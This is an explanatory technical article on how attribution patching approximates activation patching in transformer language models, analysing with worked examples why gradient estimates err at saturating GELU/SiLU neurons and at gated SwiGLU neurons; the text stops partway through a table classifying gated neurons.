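# Errors in gradient-based attribution through saturating and gated neurons

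## What do activation patching and its gradient estimates compute?

Activation patching is a standard experiment in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal parts. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces a single internal value (an activation) with its value on a different input, recomputes the rest of the network, and measures how much the output changes. Each part of the network needs its own run, which becomes impractical in large models. Attribution patching estimates the results of all those runs at once from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each activation changes slightly. The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly as the activation moves from its original value to the replacement. It is inaccurate where the response curves, which can happen in language models because their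 neurons apply curved functions.

### A transformer layer and its neurons

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score, the logit, for every token that could come next. In between, it maintains a vector at each position in the text, the residual stream, and each layer adds to that vector twice. In the formula that Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) give in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*,

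stream after layer i = stream after layer i − 1 + attention output + MLP output

The attention block has several heads, which move information from one position to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. A normalisation step rescales each block's input from the stream. GPT-2 small, used in many of the experiments below, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

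An MLP consists of neurons. Each neuron forms a weighted sum z of the normalised stream, applies a nonlinear function f to it, and adds f(z) times a fixed vector back to the stream. The sum z is the neuron's pre-activation and f(z) its post-activation. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, defined the function that GPT-2 uses and named a close relative of it:

GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)

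SiLU(z) = z · σ(z), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Both functions return almost 0 when z is strongly negative and almost z when it is strongly positive, with a bend in between.

Many newer models use gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums together. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several such designs. In the SwiGLU version a neuron's output is

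h = SiLU(g) · u

where g is the gate input and u the up input, each with its own weights. GeGLU puts GELU in place of SiLU. A gated layer therefore has three weight matrices where a plain one has two. The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families all adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), and Google's Gemma models use GeGLU.

A researcher can patch an MLP at five places, which differ in the operations between the patch and the residual stream. A gated neuron's post-activation is the whole product h.

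| Site | Steps between the patch and the residual stream |
|---|---|
| Pre-activation z (plain neuron) | The nonlinear function, then the output weights |
| Post-activation f(z) or h | The output weights, which are linear |
| Gate input g | The nonlinear function, multiplication by u, the output weights |
| Up input u | Multiplication by SiLU(g) or GELU(g), the output weights |
| MLP output | None: it adds directly to the stream |

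All the later layers come after these steps, whichever site the researcher picks.

### One patching experiment

The most familiar test case is the indirect-object task of Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the right continuation becomes "John". The two sentences are otherwise the same, so a difference between the model's activations on them comes from the identity of the giver. A patching experiment on this pair has three steps, each a forward pass (one run of the model from input to output):

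1. Run the model on the altered sentence and store its activations. This is the source run.
2. Run the model on the original sentence. This is the base run. Record the metric, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
3. Run the original sentence again, but overwrite one activation with its stored value, recompute everything after it, and read the metric again.

The effect of the patch is the metric in step 3 minus the metric in step 2. Write a for the activation's value on the base run, δ (the patch difference) for its source-run value minus its base-run value, and M for the metric as a function of this one activation. Then

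Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 sentences, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. Swapping the giver reverses the sign of the difference, so a patch that transferred all the relevant information would change the metric by about −7.

Activations that are the same in both runs have a patch difference of zero, so patching them does nothing. If both sentences call for a name next, for instance, the experiment cannot find the parts of the model that recognise this. The result also depends on which sentence serves as the base. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a component that responds only when two earlier components, A and B, both carry the right signal. Patching a corrupted value of A into a clean run breaks the behaviour, but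 patching a clean value of A into a corrupted run restores nothing, because B is still corrupted. For gradient estimates, the choice of base also determines the run in which the researcher takes the gradient.

The idea behind activation patching is older than language-model research. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes patching as a variant of causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through a given intermediate variable.

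### The first-order estimate

If M is smooth, a Taylor expansion around the base-run value gives

M(a + δ) = M(a) + ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms

∇M(a) is the gradient of the metric at the activation, and H (the Hessian) is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. Attribution patching keeps the first-order term and drops the rest:

Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

The approximation error is the measured effect minus the estimate. In the notation of Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*,

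E = Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms

Suppose a neuron's post-activation is 1 on the base run and 3 on the source run, and the metric rises by 0.2 per unit at the base value. The gradient estimate is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If patching raises the metric by 0.7, the estimate is too low by 0.3, which is more than two fifths of the effect. The leading error term is proportional to the square of the patch difference, so halving the difference would reduce the error to about a quarter as long as that term dominates.

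The choice of site affects the estimate even when it doesn't change the true effect. Replacing a plain neuron's pre-activation with its source-run value also sets the post-activation to its source-run value, so patching either one changes the output by the same amount. However, the estimate at the pre-activation includes a linear approximation of the neuron's own nonlinearity, which the estimate at the post-activation avoids. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) used post-activations in *AtP* for this reason, but their estimates still linearly approximate the nonlinearities of every later layer.

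The estimate is also additive. A layer's attention output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so its estimated effect is the sum of the heads' estimated effects. The true effects may not add up this way.

### Why researchers accept an estimate

The case for attribution patching is that it takes much less compute than activation patching. A researcher who wants to know which neurons matter has to treat each neuron at each token position as a separate candidate. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion candidates for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a language model from DeepMind. Activation patching needs a forward pass for each candidate, so a single pair of prompts would take about a month at a thousand forward passes a second.

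Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass in total. The backward pass, which training also uses to compute gradients, works from the output back to the input and gives the derivative of the metric with respect to every activation along the way. Each estimate then takes one multiplication and a sum.

Nanda proposed this method in *Attribution Patching*, a write-up of a project he carried out at Anthropic in February and March 2022. Kramár and colleagues point out that researchers had used similar first-order estimates since 2016 to decide which parts of a network to prune. Nanda calculated that in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads, patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes about as much computation as four forward passes, a 30,000-fold reduction. He conceded that the comparison is somewhat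 unfair, since a sensible researcher would patch large groups of components first and split up only the groups that matter.

He presented the estimates as a way to produce hypotheses for slower experiments to check, not as a replacement for patching. Kramár and colleagues use them similarly. They rank all candidates by the size of the estimate and then run activation patching down the list. Under this procedure, an overestimate wastes one forward pass. An underestimate can do more harm, because a neuron with a large effect and a near-zero estimate ranks so low that researchers never patch it.

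Nanda tested the method on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The estimates agreed well with activation patching for individual heads and most layer outputs, and badly for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP layer. He added a list of guesses, which he labelled as speculation, about where else the method would hold up:

- He expected it to work near the end of a circuit, for small patches such as a single head's output, for heads that mainly route information, and for moderate changes, such as an attention weight that goes from 0.3 to 0.7.
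- He expected it to fail for large patches, for early layers whose output goes through many further steps, for attention weights that start very close to 0 or 1, and for behaviours that need several features at once.
- He also expected failures in circuits where a few MLPs matter a lot, since these are more likely to be in saturation, a region where a function is nearly flat. If a patch moves a neuron out of such a region, the gradient predicts almost no change while the true change may be large.

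The experiment gave him little evidence on that last point, because the indirect-object task relies mostly on attention heads. He wrote of single neurons that he was "not sure how well it works in practice for neuron stuff".

Two other methods keep the patch difference but change the gradient. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path between the two values. Relevance patching (*RelP*, 2025) treats nonlinear operations as fixed multipliers during the backward pass.

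### From scores to circuits

Researchers usually use the scores to find a circuit. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components such as heads or neurons, often with a separate node for each token position. An edge runs from one node to another if the first node's output enters the second node's input. A circuit is a small part of this graph that is responsible for some behaviour. For example, the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the indirect-object task has 26 attention heads.

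Researchers can also score the edge between two nodes. Because the residual stream is a sum, they can replace the earlier node's contribution to the later node's input without editing any other node's input. The gradient estimate for an edge is the change in the earlier node's output times the gradient at the later node's input. There are far more edges than nodes, so using this estimate instead of patching saves even more computation for edges than for nodes.

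To turn scores into a circuit, Arora and colleagues average each node's score over 300 pairs of prompts and keep the k nodes with the highest averages, for various values of k. Zhang and Wang rank attention heads and keep as many as there are in the circuit already known for the task. In both cases, an approximation error changes the circuit only if it moves a node across the cutoff, so a large error on a top-ranked node may leave the circuit unchanged, while a small error near the cutoff may replace one node with another.

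The usual test of a circuit is to ablate everything outside it, typically by setting those activations to their average over a dataset, and to see how much of the behaviour remains. Arora and colleagues define

faithfulness = (metric with only the circuit intact − metric with everything ablated) / (metric of the full model − metric with everything ablated)

Completeness is the same fraction with the circuit ablated and the rest of the model intact. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. Wang and colleagues define completeness more strictly, also requiring the circuit and the full model to behave alike when the same nodes are removed from both. Their circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. But when they removed the worst set of nodes they could find, the logit differences of the circuit and the model were 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the full model's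 logit difference with nothing removed.

These tests measure the joint effect of patching or ablating many nodes at once, whereas the scores describe the effect of each node alone. The two can differ greatly even when the scores contain no approximation error. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) quantifies this limit for a family of cubic functions. When the connections between sites are affine (linear plus a constant), patching one site at a time cannot detect 30.0% of the family's dimensions with two sites, and 71.4% with five. Activation patching is the right standard for judging attribution patching, because it is the quantity the gradient approximates, but it is a weaker standard for judging a circuit.

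### The tasks

Besides the indirect-object task, three others supply most of the measurements. In the greater-than task, from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), the model has to finish "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. The metric is the total probability of numbers above 32 minus the total probability of the others. In subject-verb agreement, the model has to continue "The parents" with "are", and the source prompt is "The parent", which calls for "is". In factual completion, it has to continue "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and the source prompt might use the Louvre instead.

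Greater-than is the most informative of these tasks about neurons in GPT-2, because Hanna and colleagues found that most of the computation for it happens in the MLPs of the last four layers. But experiments on the same task can be set up differently. Hanna and colleagues made their second prompt by changing the start year to one ending in 01. Zhang and Wang put a random token at a fixed position, for both greater-than and factual completion, and used the log-probability of the correct token as the metric. The patch differences and the curvature can differ between two such set-ups, and so can the errors.

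## What goes wrong at a single GELU or SiLU neuron?

A gradient estimate at a neuron's pre-activation approximates the neuron's response with a straight line, the tangent at its base-run value. For a GELU or SiLU neuron, the estimate is badly wrong when a patch moves the neuron across the bend between its flat, inactive side and its nearly straight, active side. It misses most of the effect if the neuron is inactive in the base run and exaggerates the effect if the neuron is active.

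### Where the curves are flat, bent and straight

The slopes of the two functions are

GELU′(z) = Φ(z) + z · φ(z)

SiLU′(z) = σ(z) · (1 + z · (1 − σ(z)))

where φ(z) is the standard normal density, the bell curve whose accumulated area is Φ(z). The second derivatives, which measure how fast the slope changes, are

GELU″(z) = φ(z) · (2 − z²)

SiLU″(z) = σ(z) · (1 − σ(z)) · (2 + z · (1 − 2σ(z)))

*Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (Omae, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) derives the GELU formulas and their extreme values. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2017) gives the SiLU ones.

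| | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest point | −0.17, at z = −0.75 | −0.28, at z = −1.28 |
| Smallest slope | −0.13, at z = −1.41 | −0.10, at z = −2.40 |
| Largest slope | 1.13, at z = 1.41 | 1.10, at z = 2.40 |
| Region that curves upward | −1.41 to 1.41 | −2.40 to 2.40 |
| Largest second derivative | 0.80, at z = 0 | 0.50, at z = 0 |

From left to right, each function starts almost flat just below zero and falls slowly to its minimum, so its slope is slightly negative over that stretch. It then bends upward through zero and straightens, with a slope close to 1. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) proves that for positive z, GELU(z) differs from z by at most φ(z), which is only 0.0044 at z = 3. SiLU approaches its limiting slopes of 0 and 1 more slowly, and its slope at −6 is about the same as GELU's at −3.

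Hendrycks and Gimpel describe GELU as curved at all points, but almost all the bending happens within two or three units of zero. The effect of a patch is therefore much easier to estimate if the patch stays on one side of this region than if it crosses it.

### One patch in both directions

Suppose a SiLU neuron has a pre-activation of −4 in the base run and 2 in the source run. Its output rises from −0.07 to 1.76, a change of +1.83. The tangent slope at −4 is −0.053, so the gradient estimate is −0.053 × 6 = −0.32. The estimate is far too small and has the wrong sign, because at −4 the function is still decreasing towards its minimum.

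Swapping the two runs makes the true change −1.83. The tangent slope at 2 is 1.09, so the estimate is 1.09 × (−6) = −6.54, which now has the right sign but is 3.6 times too large.

| Base run → source run | True change | Tangent slope | Estimate | Error (true − estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 → 2 | +1.83 | −0.053 | −0.32 | +2.15 |
| 2 → −4 | −1.83 | 1.091 | −6.54 | +4.71 |

The secant slope, which would give the right answer, is 0.31 in both directions. Averaging the sizes of the two estimates, with their signs aligned, gives 3.11, which is still 70% too large. A GELU neuron behaves similarly. Its true change is 1.95 in size, and the two estimates are −0.003 and −6.51.

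What determines the size of each error is easier to see with ReLU, which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and which both functions approach far from zero. If a ReLU neuron's input is −a in one run and b in the other, with a and b both positive, then switching the neuron on changes its output by b. The estimate using the gradient at −a is 0, so the error is b. Switching the neuron off changes its output by −b, but the estimate using the gradient at b is −(a + b), so the error has size a.

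A missed neuron thus loses its whole contribution, while an inflated neuron gains an amount that depends on how far below zero it goes in the source run and has no effect on the real output. The inflation factor, 1 + a/b, has no upper limit. When a SiLU neuron goes from 0.5 to −6, its output changes by only −0.33, but the estimate is −4.81, almost 15 times as large. Neurons that contribute very little can therefore rank above important ones.

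### The choice of base run

In the subject-verb task, one neuron might be active after "The parents" and another after "The parent". With "The parents" as the base run, the patch switches the plural neuron off and the singular neuron on, so the estimate inflates the plural neuron's effect and misses the singular neuron's. With "The parent" as the base run, the errors are reversed.

Neither base run works well for every neuron, because most pairs of prompts switch some neurons on and others off. When researchers use the scores to decide what to patch next, missing a neuron is a worse error than overestimating one, so it can help to compute the estimates in both directions. Each neuron that switches then gets one score from the run where it is active, and that score is too large instead of close to zero.

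Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found inflated estimates in practice. They introduced edge attribution patching, which scores edges using gradients from the clean run, and compared its scores with activation patching on a task of completing Python documentation. For the edge with the most conspicuous error, they moved the activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value. The metric rose and then levelled off, so the tangent at the clean end overestimated the total change. The curves for the other outlying edges they checked had the same shape.

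They also fitted a line to all the scores and took its slope of 0.53 to suggest that the estimates are about twice as large as they should be overall. That inference is weaker, because the fit had an R² of only 0.27, and two equally spread but weakly correlated sets of scores would also produce a slope near 0.5. The model also has only attention layers, so the curvature came from something other than a GELU neuron. The experiment shows that tangents can overshoot in real models, but it doesn't measure how often MLP neurons cause this.

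### Does the gradient vanish when a neuron is "fully activated"?

Papers that recommend integrated gradients often explain gradient errors with a statement about active neurons. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), which studies GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Qwen2.5-7B, states, "When a neuron is fully activated, the local gradient is near zero". *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), by the same lead authors, repeats the explanation for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The GPT models use GELU, and the Qwen and Llama models use SiLU inside gated neurons, where a second input scales the slope.

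The statement is true of sigmoid and tanh, two older functions that level off at both ends. It is false of GELU and SiLU, as their slopes show:

| Function | Slope at −4 | Slope at 0 | Slope at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.018 | 0.25 | 0.018 |
| Tanh | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |
| SiLU | −0.053 | 0.5 | 1.053 |
| GELU | −0.0005 | 0.5 | 1.0005 |

The statement concerns an important active neuron that the patch switches off. If a sigmoid neuron's input goes from 4 to −4, its output falls by 0.96 but the estimated fall is 0.14, so the method does miss most of the effect. If a SiLU neuron's input changes by the same amount, from 4 to −4, its output falls by 4.00 but the estimated fall is 8.42, about twice the actual effect.

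When an active SiLU neuron stays active, the estimate is good even for a large patch. Moving the input from 4 to 8 raises the output by 4.07, and the estimate is 4.21.

Other papers place the flat region correctly. *TeLU Activation Function for Fast and Stable Deep Learning* (2024) describes SiLU as saturating towards zero on the inactive side and approaching the identity function on the active side. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a ReLU unit on its inactive side as the standard example of saturation. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) analyzes such a unit, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), with both inputs at 0. Both gradients are zero there, but raising both inputs to 2 would raise the output to 2. The paper adds that GELU has a similar, nearly flat region.

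The mistaken version may come from earlier work on functions that level off at the top, where a unit that is "fully on" does have zero gradient. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) illustrates saturation with a unit whose output cannot rise above 1. (The paper prints the formula as max(y, 1), but its description fits min(y, 1).) Once the input passes 1, the gradient is zero, even though the output is higher than at the baseline input of 0.

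A more defensible reading is that the flatness belongs to the whole network. The gradient of the metric at a pre-activation is the neuron's own slope times the metric's sensitivity to the neuron's output, and that sensitivity can be near zero even when the neuron is active. Syed and colleagues point out an extreme case. Some researchers use KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, to compare the patched model's output with the original. Before any patch, the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is zero at every neuron, active or not.

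*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) used the term in this wider sense, for a prediction function that flattens near the input. In its experiment on Inception, an image classifier, pixel intensities rose from zero to their real values. For most images, the output levelled off by about 20% of full intensity, even when the final score was well below 1.

Several recent definitions also don't mention active neurons. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), the single-point gradient underestimates an effect when the loss surface is locally flat at the clean input. *EAP-GP* (2025) defines saturation as a stretch of the path between two activations where the loss gradient stays close to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls the estimate unreliable wherever the gradient at the clean activation is close to zero. These definitions are correct but cover only the missed neuron. The inflated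 neuron in the worked example has a slope above 1, so a researcher who checks only for small gradients would not find it.

### Patching before and after the nonlinearity

All the errors so far arise because the estimate has to cross the neuron's own curve. Write h = f(z) for the post-activation and m(h) for the metric as a function of it. The two possible estimates are

estimate at the pre-activation = m′(h) · f′(z) · (change in z)

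estimate at the post-activation = m′(h) · (change in h)

The post-activation estimate needs no extra computation, because the source run already gives the true change in h. Suppose the metric rises by 0.5 per unit of h, and everything after the neuron is linear. For the SiLU neuron that goes from −4 to 2, the true effect is 0.5 × 1.83 = 0.92. The post-activation estimate is also 0.92, but the pre-activation estimate is −0.16.

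Zhang and Wang found that estimates in Pythia-2.8B, a GELU model, had a median error of 35.4% at pre-activations and 6.2% at post-activations. Patching a given neuron has the same true effect at either site, so most of the pre-activation error appears to come from the neuron's own activation function.

This sits awkwardly with their main conclusion, that the dominant error comes from the later network and not from local curvature. They argue that the later steps are mostly linear and so pass on little of the neuron's curvature. But the chain rule gives

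d²M/dz² = m′(h) · f″(z) + m″(h) · f′(z)²

If everything after the neuron is linear, the second term disappears but the first remains, because linear steps rescale the neuron's curvature without removing it. Their conclusion is more plausible for attention heads and post-activations, where no neuron's activation function lies between the patch and its immediate output.

A researcher who only wants to rank neurons can therefore avoid this error by working with post-activations. This doesn't work for edges into a neuron, because an edge patch changes one part of the neuron's input. That change has to pass through the nonlinearity, so the estimate uses the tangent slope f′(z). The same is true of any patch to an earlier head, neuron or residual-stream vector, because its effect passes through the nonlinearity of every later neuron it reaches. Some proposed repairs replace the tangent slope at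 these nonlinearities with one closer to the secant slope.

The curve of a single neuron can also make the joint effect of several edges differ from the sum of their isolated effects. Suppose three heads each raise a SiLU neuron's pre-activation by 2, together moving it from −4 to 2. Patching one edge alone moves the pre-activation from −4 to −2 and changes the output by −0.17. The gradient estimate, −0.11, has the right sign and roughly the right size. But patching all three edges changes the output by +1.83, while the three isolated effects add up to −0.50.

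### When a patch is small enough

For small patches, the second derivative limits the error. Taylor's theorem gives

|true change in f − f′(z) · δ| ≤ ½ · (largest |f″|) · δ²

With the values in the first table, the limit is 0.40δ² for GELU and 0.25δ² for SiLU. If the later layers are linear, multiplying this limit by the size of m′(h) converts it into units of the metric.

Near zero, where both functions bend most, the limit is close to the actual error. A SiLU neuron that goes from 0 to 0.5 changes its output by 0.311. The estimate is 0.250, so the error is 0.061, or 20% of the true change, just under the limit of 0.0625. For GELU, the same patch gives an error of 28%. Reducing the patch to 0.1 lowers the SiLU error to about 5%.

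The quadratic limit stops being useful for large patches. SiLU's slope lies between −0.10 and 1.10, so the tangent and secant slopes differ by at most 1.2, and the error is at most 1.2|δ|. For GELU, the error is at most 1.26|δ|. These linear limits are tighter than the quadratic ones once the patch exceeds about 4.8 for SiLU or 3.2 for GELU. In the worked example, where δ is 6 and the true change is 1.83, the quadratic limit is 9.0 and the linear limit is 7.2, so neither is tight enough to establish even the sign of the effect.

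It also limits only the absolute error. Each curve has zero slope at its lowest point, so the estimate there is zero and the relative error is 100% for any patch, however small.

Using the largest curvature between the two values, instead of the largest anywhere, gives a tighter limit. For the SiLU neuron that goes from 4 to 8, this limit is 0.26 and the actual error is 0.14. But a researcher who knows both values can calculate the change in f exactly. A limit would be most useful for the later neurons that a patch affects indirectly, but the researcher doesn't know how far those neurons move without running the patched model.

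Adding the second-order term, ½f″(z)δ², does not reliably fix the estimate either. At −4 the SiLU curve bends slightly downward, so the correction changes the estimate from −0.32 to −0.91, further from the true +1.83. In the other direction, it improves the estimate only from −6.54 to −5.64. The remaining error depends on the third derivative, which Zhang and Wang put at no more than 0.78 for GELU and 0.31 for SiLU. For a SiLU patch of 6, this bound guarantees only that the corrected estimate is within about 11 of the true value.

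When they tried this local term as a correction in real models, the error exceeded 750%, worse than with no correction. Their stated formula also omits the factor m′(h), so it measures a change in the neuron's output rather than in the metric. The error could therefore come from the failure of local curvature, the mismatch of units, or both. The worked example shows that the correction can fail even when the units are right.

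## What changes when a neuron multiplies two inputs?

A gated neuron multiplies two numbers. When a patch changes both, part of the change in the output is the product of the two changes, and attribution patching leaves that part out. This error is separate from the one that a curved activation function causes, and it would remain if the gate function were linear. When a patch opens a SwiGLU neuron's gate and also increases its up input, the missing part can be nearly the whole effect.

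### The change in three parts

Write g and u for the base-run values of the gate and up inputs, δg and δu for their patch differences, and ΔS for the change in the gated factor, SiLU(g + δg) − SiLU(g). Multiplying out the source-run product gives

change in h = u · ΔS + SiLU(g) · δu + ΔS · δu

The change in h is the sum of the change due to the gate alone, the change due to the up input alone, and a product term that is zero unless both change. If both factors are positive and growing, h is the area of a rectangle whose sides are the two factors. Lengthening both sides adds a strip along each side and a corner where the strips meet, and the product term is the area of that corner.

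The gradient estimate is

estimate = u · SiLU′(g) · δg + SiLU(g) · δu

so the error is

error = u · (ΔS − SiLU′(g) · δg) + ΔS · δu

The first term is the curve error of a plain SiLU neuron, multiplied by u. The second is the whole product term. The same formulas hold for GeGLU with GELU in place of SiLU. The examples below give errors in units of h, which is enough if everything after the neuron is linear.

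### A product without a curve

Without the gate function, the neuron computes h = g · u. If a patch moves (g, u) from (1, 1) to (3, 3), the output rises from 1 to 9. Of this change of 8, 2 comes from the gate, 2 from the up input and 4 from the product of their changes. The gradient at the start gives an estimate of 1 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 4, half the true change. The gradient at the end gives 3 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 12.

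The average of 4 and 12 is exactly 8, and this works for any pure product. The gradient at the start omits the product term, and the gradient at the end counts it twice. (Averaging gradients along the straight line between the two points also gives 8.)

The error shrinks quickly as the patch gets smaller. If both factors grow by 10%, the gradient estimate misses about 5% of the change in output. The estimate can also be nonzero when the output doesn't change. When (g, u) goes from (1, 3) to (3, 1), the output is 3 before and after, but the gradient at the starting point predicts a rise of 4.

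For a plain SiLU neuron that goes from 4 to 8, the gradient estimate was within about 4% of the true change. Suppose the same SiLU is a gate, and the up input goes from 1 to 3 at the same time. The output rises by 20.06, but the gradient estimate is 12.07, about 40% too low. The SiLU's curvature contributes only −0.14 to the error of 8.00. Checking whether the gate is in a curved region would not reveal the problem, because most of the error comes from the mixed second derivative, ∂²h/∂g∂u = SiLU′(g), which is close to 1 whenever the gate is open.

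### A product with a curve

If the gate input goes from −4 to 2, as in the earlier SiLU example, and the up input goes from 0.1 to 3, the output rises from −0.01 to 5.28. The estimated change is −0.24, with −0.03 from the gate input and −0.21 from the up input.

| | Gate opens: (−4, 0.1) → (2, 3) | Gate closes: (2, 3) → (−4, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| True change in h | +5.29 | −5.29 |
| Gradient estimate | −0.24 | −24.74 |
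| Error from the curve | +0.21 | +14.13 |
| Error from the product | +5.32 | +5.32 |
| Total error | +5.53 | +19.45 |

When the gate opens, the product accounts for 96% of the error. The curve error is small only because the up input, which multiplies it, starts at 0.1. When the gate closes, the up input starts at 3, and the curve accounts for 73% of the error. Averaging the two estimates no longer works, because with the signs aligned it gives 12.25, more than twice the true change.

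The two sources of error are partly linked, because the product term contains ΔS, which depends on the curve. If the gate followed its tangent at −4, ΔS would be −0.32 instead of +1.83, and the product term would be −0.92 instead of +5.32. A second-order correction at the base run uses this same tangent slope for the product term, and it would move the estimate from −0.24 to −1.22, further from the true +5.29.

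### Gate input, up input or finished product

A researcher who builds a circuit has to decide which of these values is a node. The choice affects the true effect as well as the estimate, unlike the choice between the pre-activation and post-activation of a plain neuron. In the worked example:

| What the patch replaces | Gate opens: effect (estimate) | Gate closes: effect (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
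| Gate input only | +0.18 (−0.03) | −5.50 (−19.63) |
| Up input only | −0.21 (−0.21) | −5.11 (−5.11) |
| Both inputs, through an earlier component | +5.29 (−0.24) | −5.29 (−24.74) |
| Finished product h | +5.29 (+5.29) | −5.29 (−5.29) |

Scoring the neuron's product avoids both errors inside the neuron, because only linear output weights lie between the product and the residual stream. This is the best choice for ranking neurons, but the score doesn't show whether the gate or the up input was responsible.

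Scoring the up input is also exact within the neuron, because h is linear in u while g is fixed. But the exact score can be uninformative when the gate is closed in the base run, because changing the up input then does almost nothing, and activation patching gives the same result. Scoring the gate input brings back the curve error, multiplied by u, so the score is near zero for any neuron whose up input is near zero in the base run.

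If the gate and up inputs are separate nodes, neither node's isolated effect includes the product term. Patching them one at a time into the closed neuron changes the output by +0.18 and −0.21, while patching both changes it by +5.29. More accurate estimates cannot recover the missing term, because these are already the true isolated effects. With the open neuron as the base, each input alone appears responsible for nearly the whole change, because either one can shut the neuron off.

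Zhang and Wang note that patching several components together adds mixed second-derivative terms, which affect circuit-level totals but not the ranking of single components. This is true of the product term when the gate and up inputs are separate nodes. But an attention head that feeds both inputs of a later neuron changes both at once, so the product term is part of that head's own effect and can change its rank. Zhang and Wang's single-neuron measurements don't show how often this happens, because they cover only plain GELU neurons. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, which uses SwiGLU, they patched whole MLP outputs, which come after the multiplication.

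One way to divide the credit is to average each input's effect over the two orders of patching. The gate's effect is +0.18 if it changes first and +5.50 if it changes after the up input, an average of +2.84. The up input's average is +2.45, and the two averages add up to the total effect of +5.29. Game theorists call this division the Shapley value. It gives half the product term to each input, which is a convention, not a finding about the model. Relevance patching's "half rule" also divides credit equally at a multiplication.

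*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) makes the division of credit between the gate and up paths adjustable. The method attributes a model's output score on a single run, without a source run, by passing credit backward through the two paths with weights that add up to 1. Without these weights, multiplying each factor by its gradient would count the output twice, giving 9 + 9 = 18 for h = 3 × 3 = 9.

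When the weights were varied on a factual-completion dataset, scores for input tokens were most faithful with 50–70% of the weight on "content" paths, which include the up input. Scores for heads and neurons were most faithful with about 20% on content paths and the rest on "control" paths, which include the gate. The default is an equal split. The evidence for any particular split between gate and up input is limited, because the main comparison also changed the weights inside attention. The paper acknowledges that the method discards mixed second derivatives and may be less faithful where components interact strongly.

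### Attributing knowledge through one factor

Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, searched Llama-2-7B for neurons that hold particular knowledge. They turned questions into multiple-choice form and scored each neuron by raising one of its two factors from zero to its actual value in 16 steps, summing the gradient of the correct answer's probability along the way. They could have used either the up input or the output of the SiLU gate, and chose the up input because using it identified better neurons in an empirical comparison.

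This result is hard to interpret, because their formula should give the same score for either factor. Suppose the gated factor is 1.76 and the up input is 3. Raising either one from 0 to its full value, with the other fixed, takes the product from 0 to 5.28 in equal steps. The rest of the model receives only the product, so the probability changes in the same way in both cases. If the comparison favoured one factor, something else must have differed, such as scaling the gate before the SiLU instead of after it.

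The choice of factor also seems to explain little of the method's success. Chen and colleagues doubled the up inputs of the selected neurons and compared the change in the correct answer's probability on related and unrelated questions. On their language dataset, the full method had a ratio of 41.2. Without the step that gives less weight to neurons that recur across many questions, the ratio was 6.5, about the same as the 6.7 of an adapted earlier method. Most of the gain therefore came from that step, and the study gives little reason to prefer the up input as a node when comparing two runs.

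### When both factors move together

Both inputs of a gated neuron are weighted sums of the same normalised stream. If a patch changes that stream by a vector d, then

δg = w_gate · d and δu = w_up · d

so how the factors move together depends on the directions of the two weight vectors and on the patch. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, measured these directions in 12 models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. They sorted neurons into six classes by the cosine similarity of the output weights with the up and gate weights, treating a cosine as clearly different from zero if its size exceeds 0.5.

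| Class | Up and output weights | Gate and output weights | Typical relation of gate and up weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Same direction | Aligned | Aligned |
| Depletion | Opposite directions | Aligned | Aligned |
| Conditional enrichment | Same direction | Perpendicular | Perpendicular |
| Conditional depletion | Opposite directions | Perpendicular | Perpendicular |
| Proportional change | Perpendicular | Aligned | Perpendicular |
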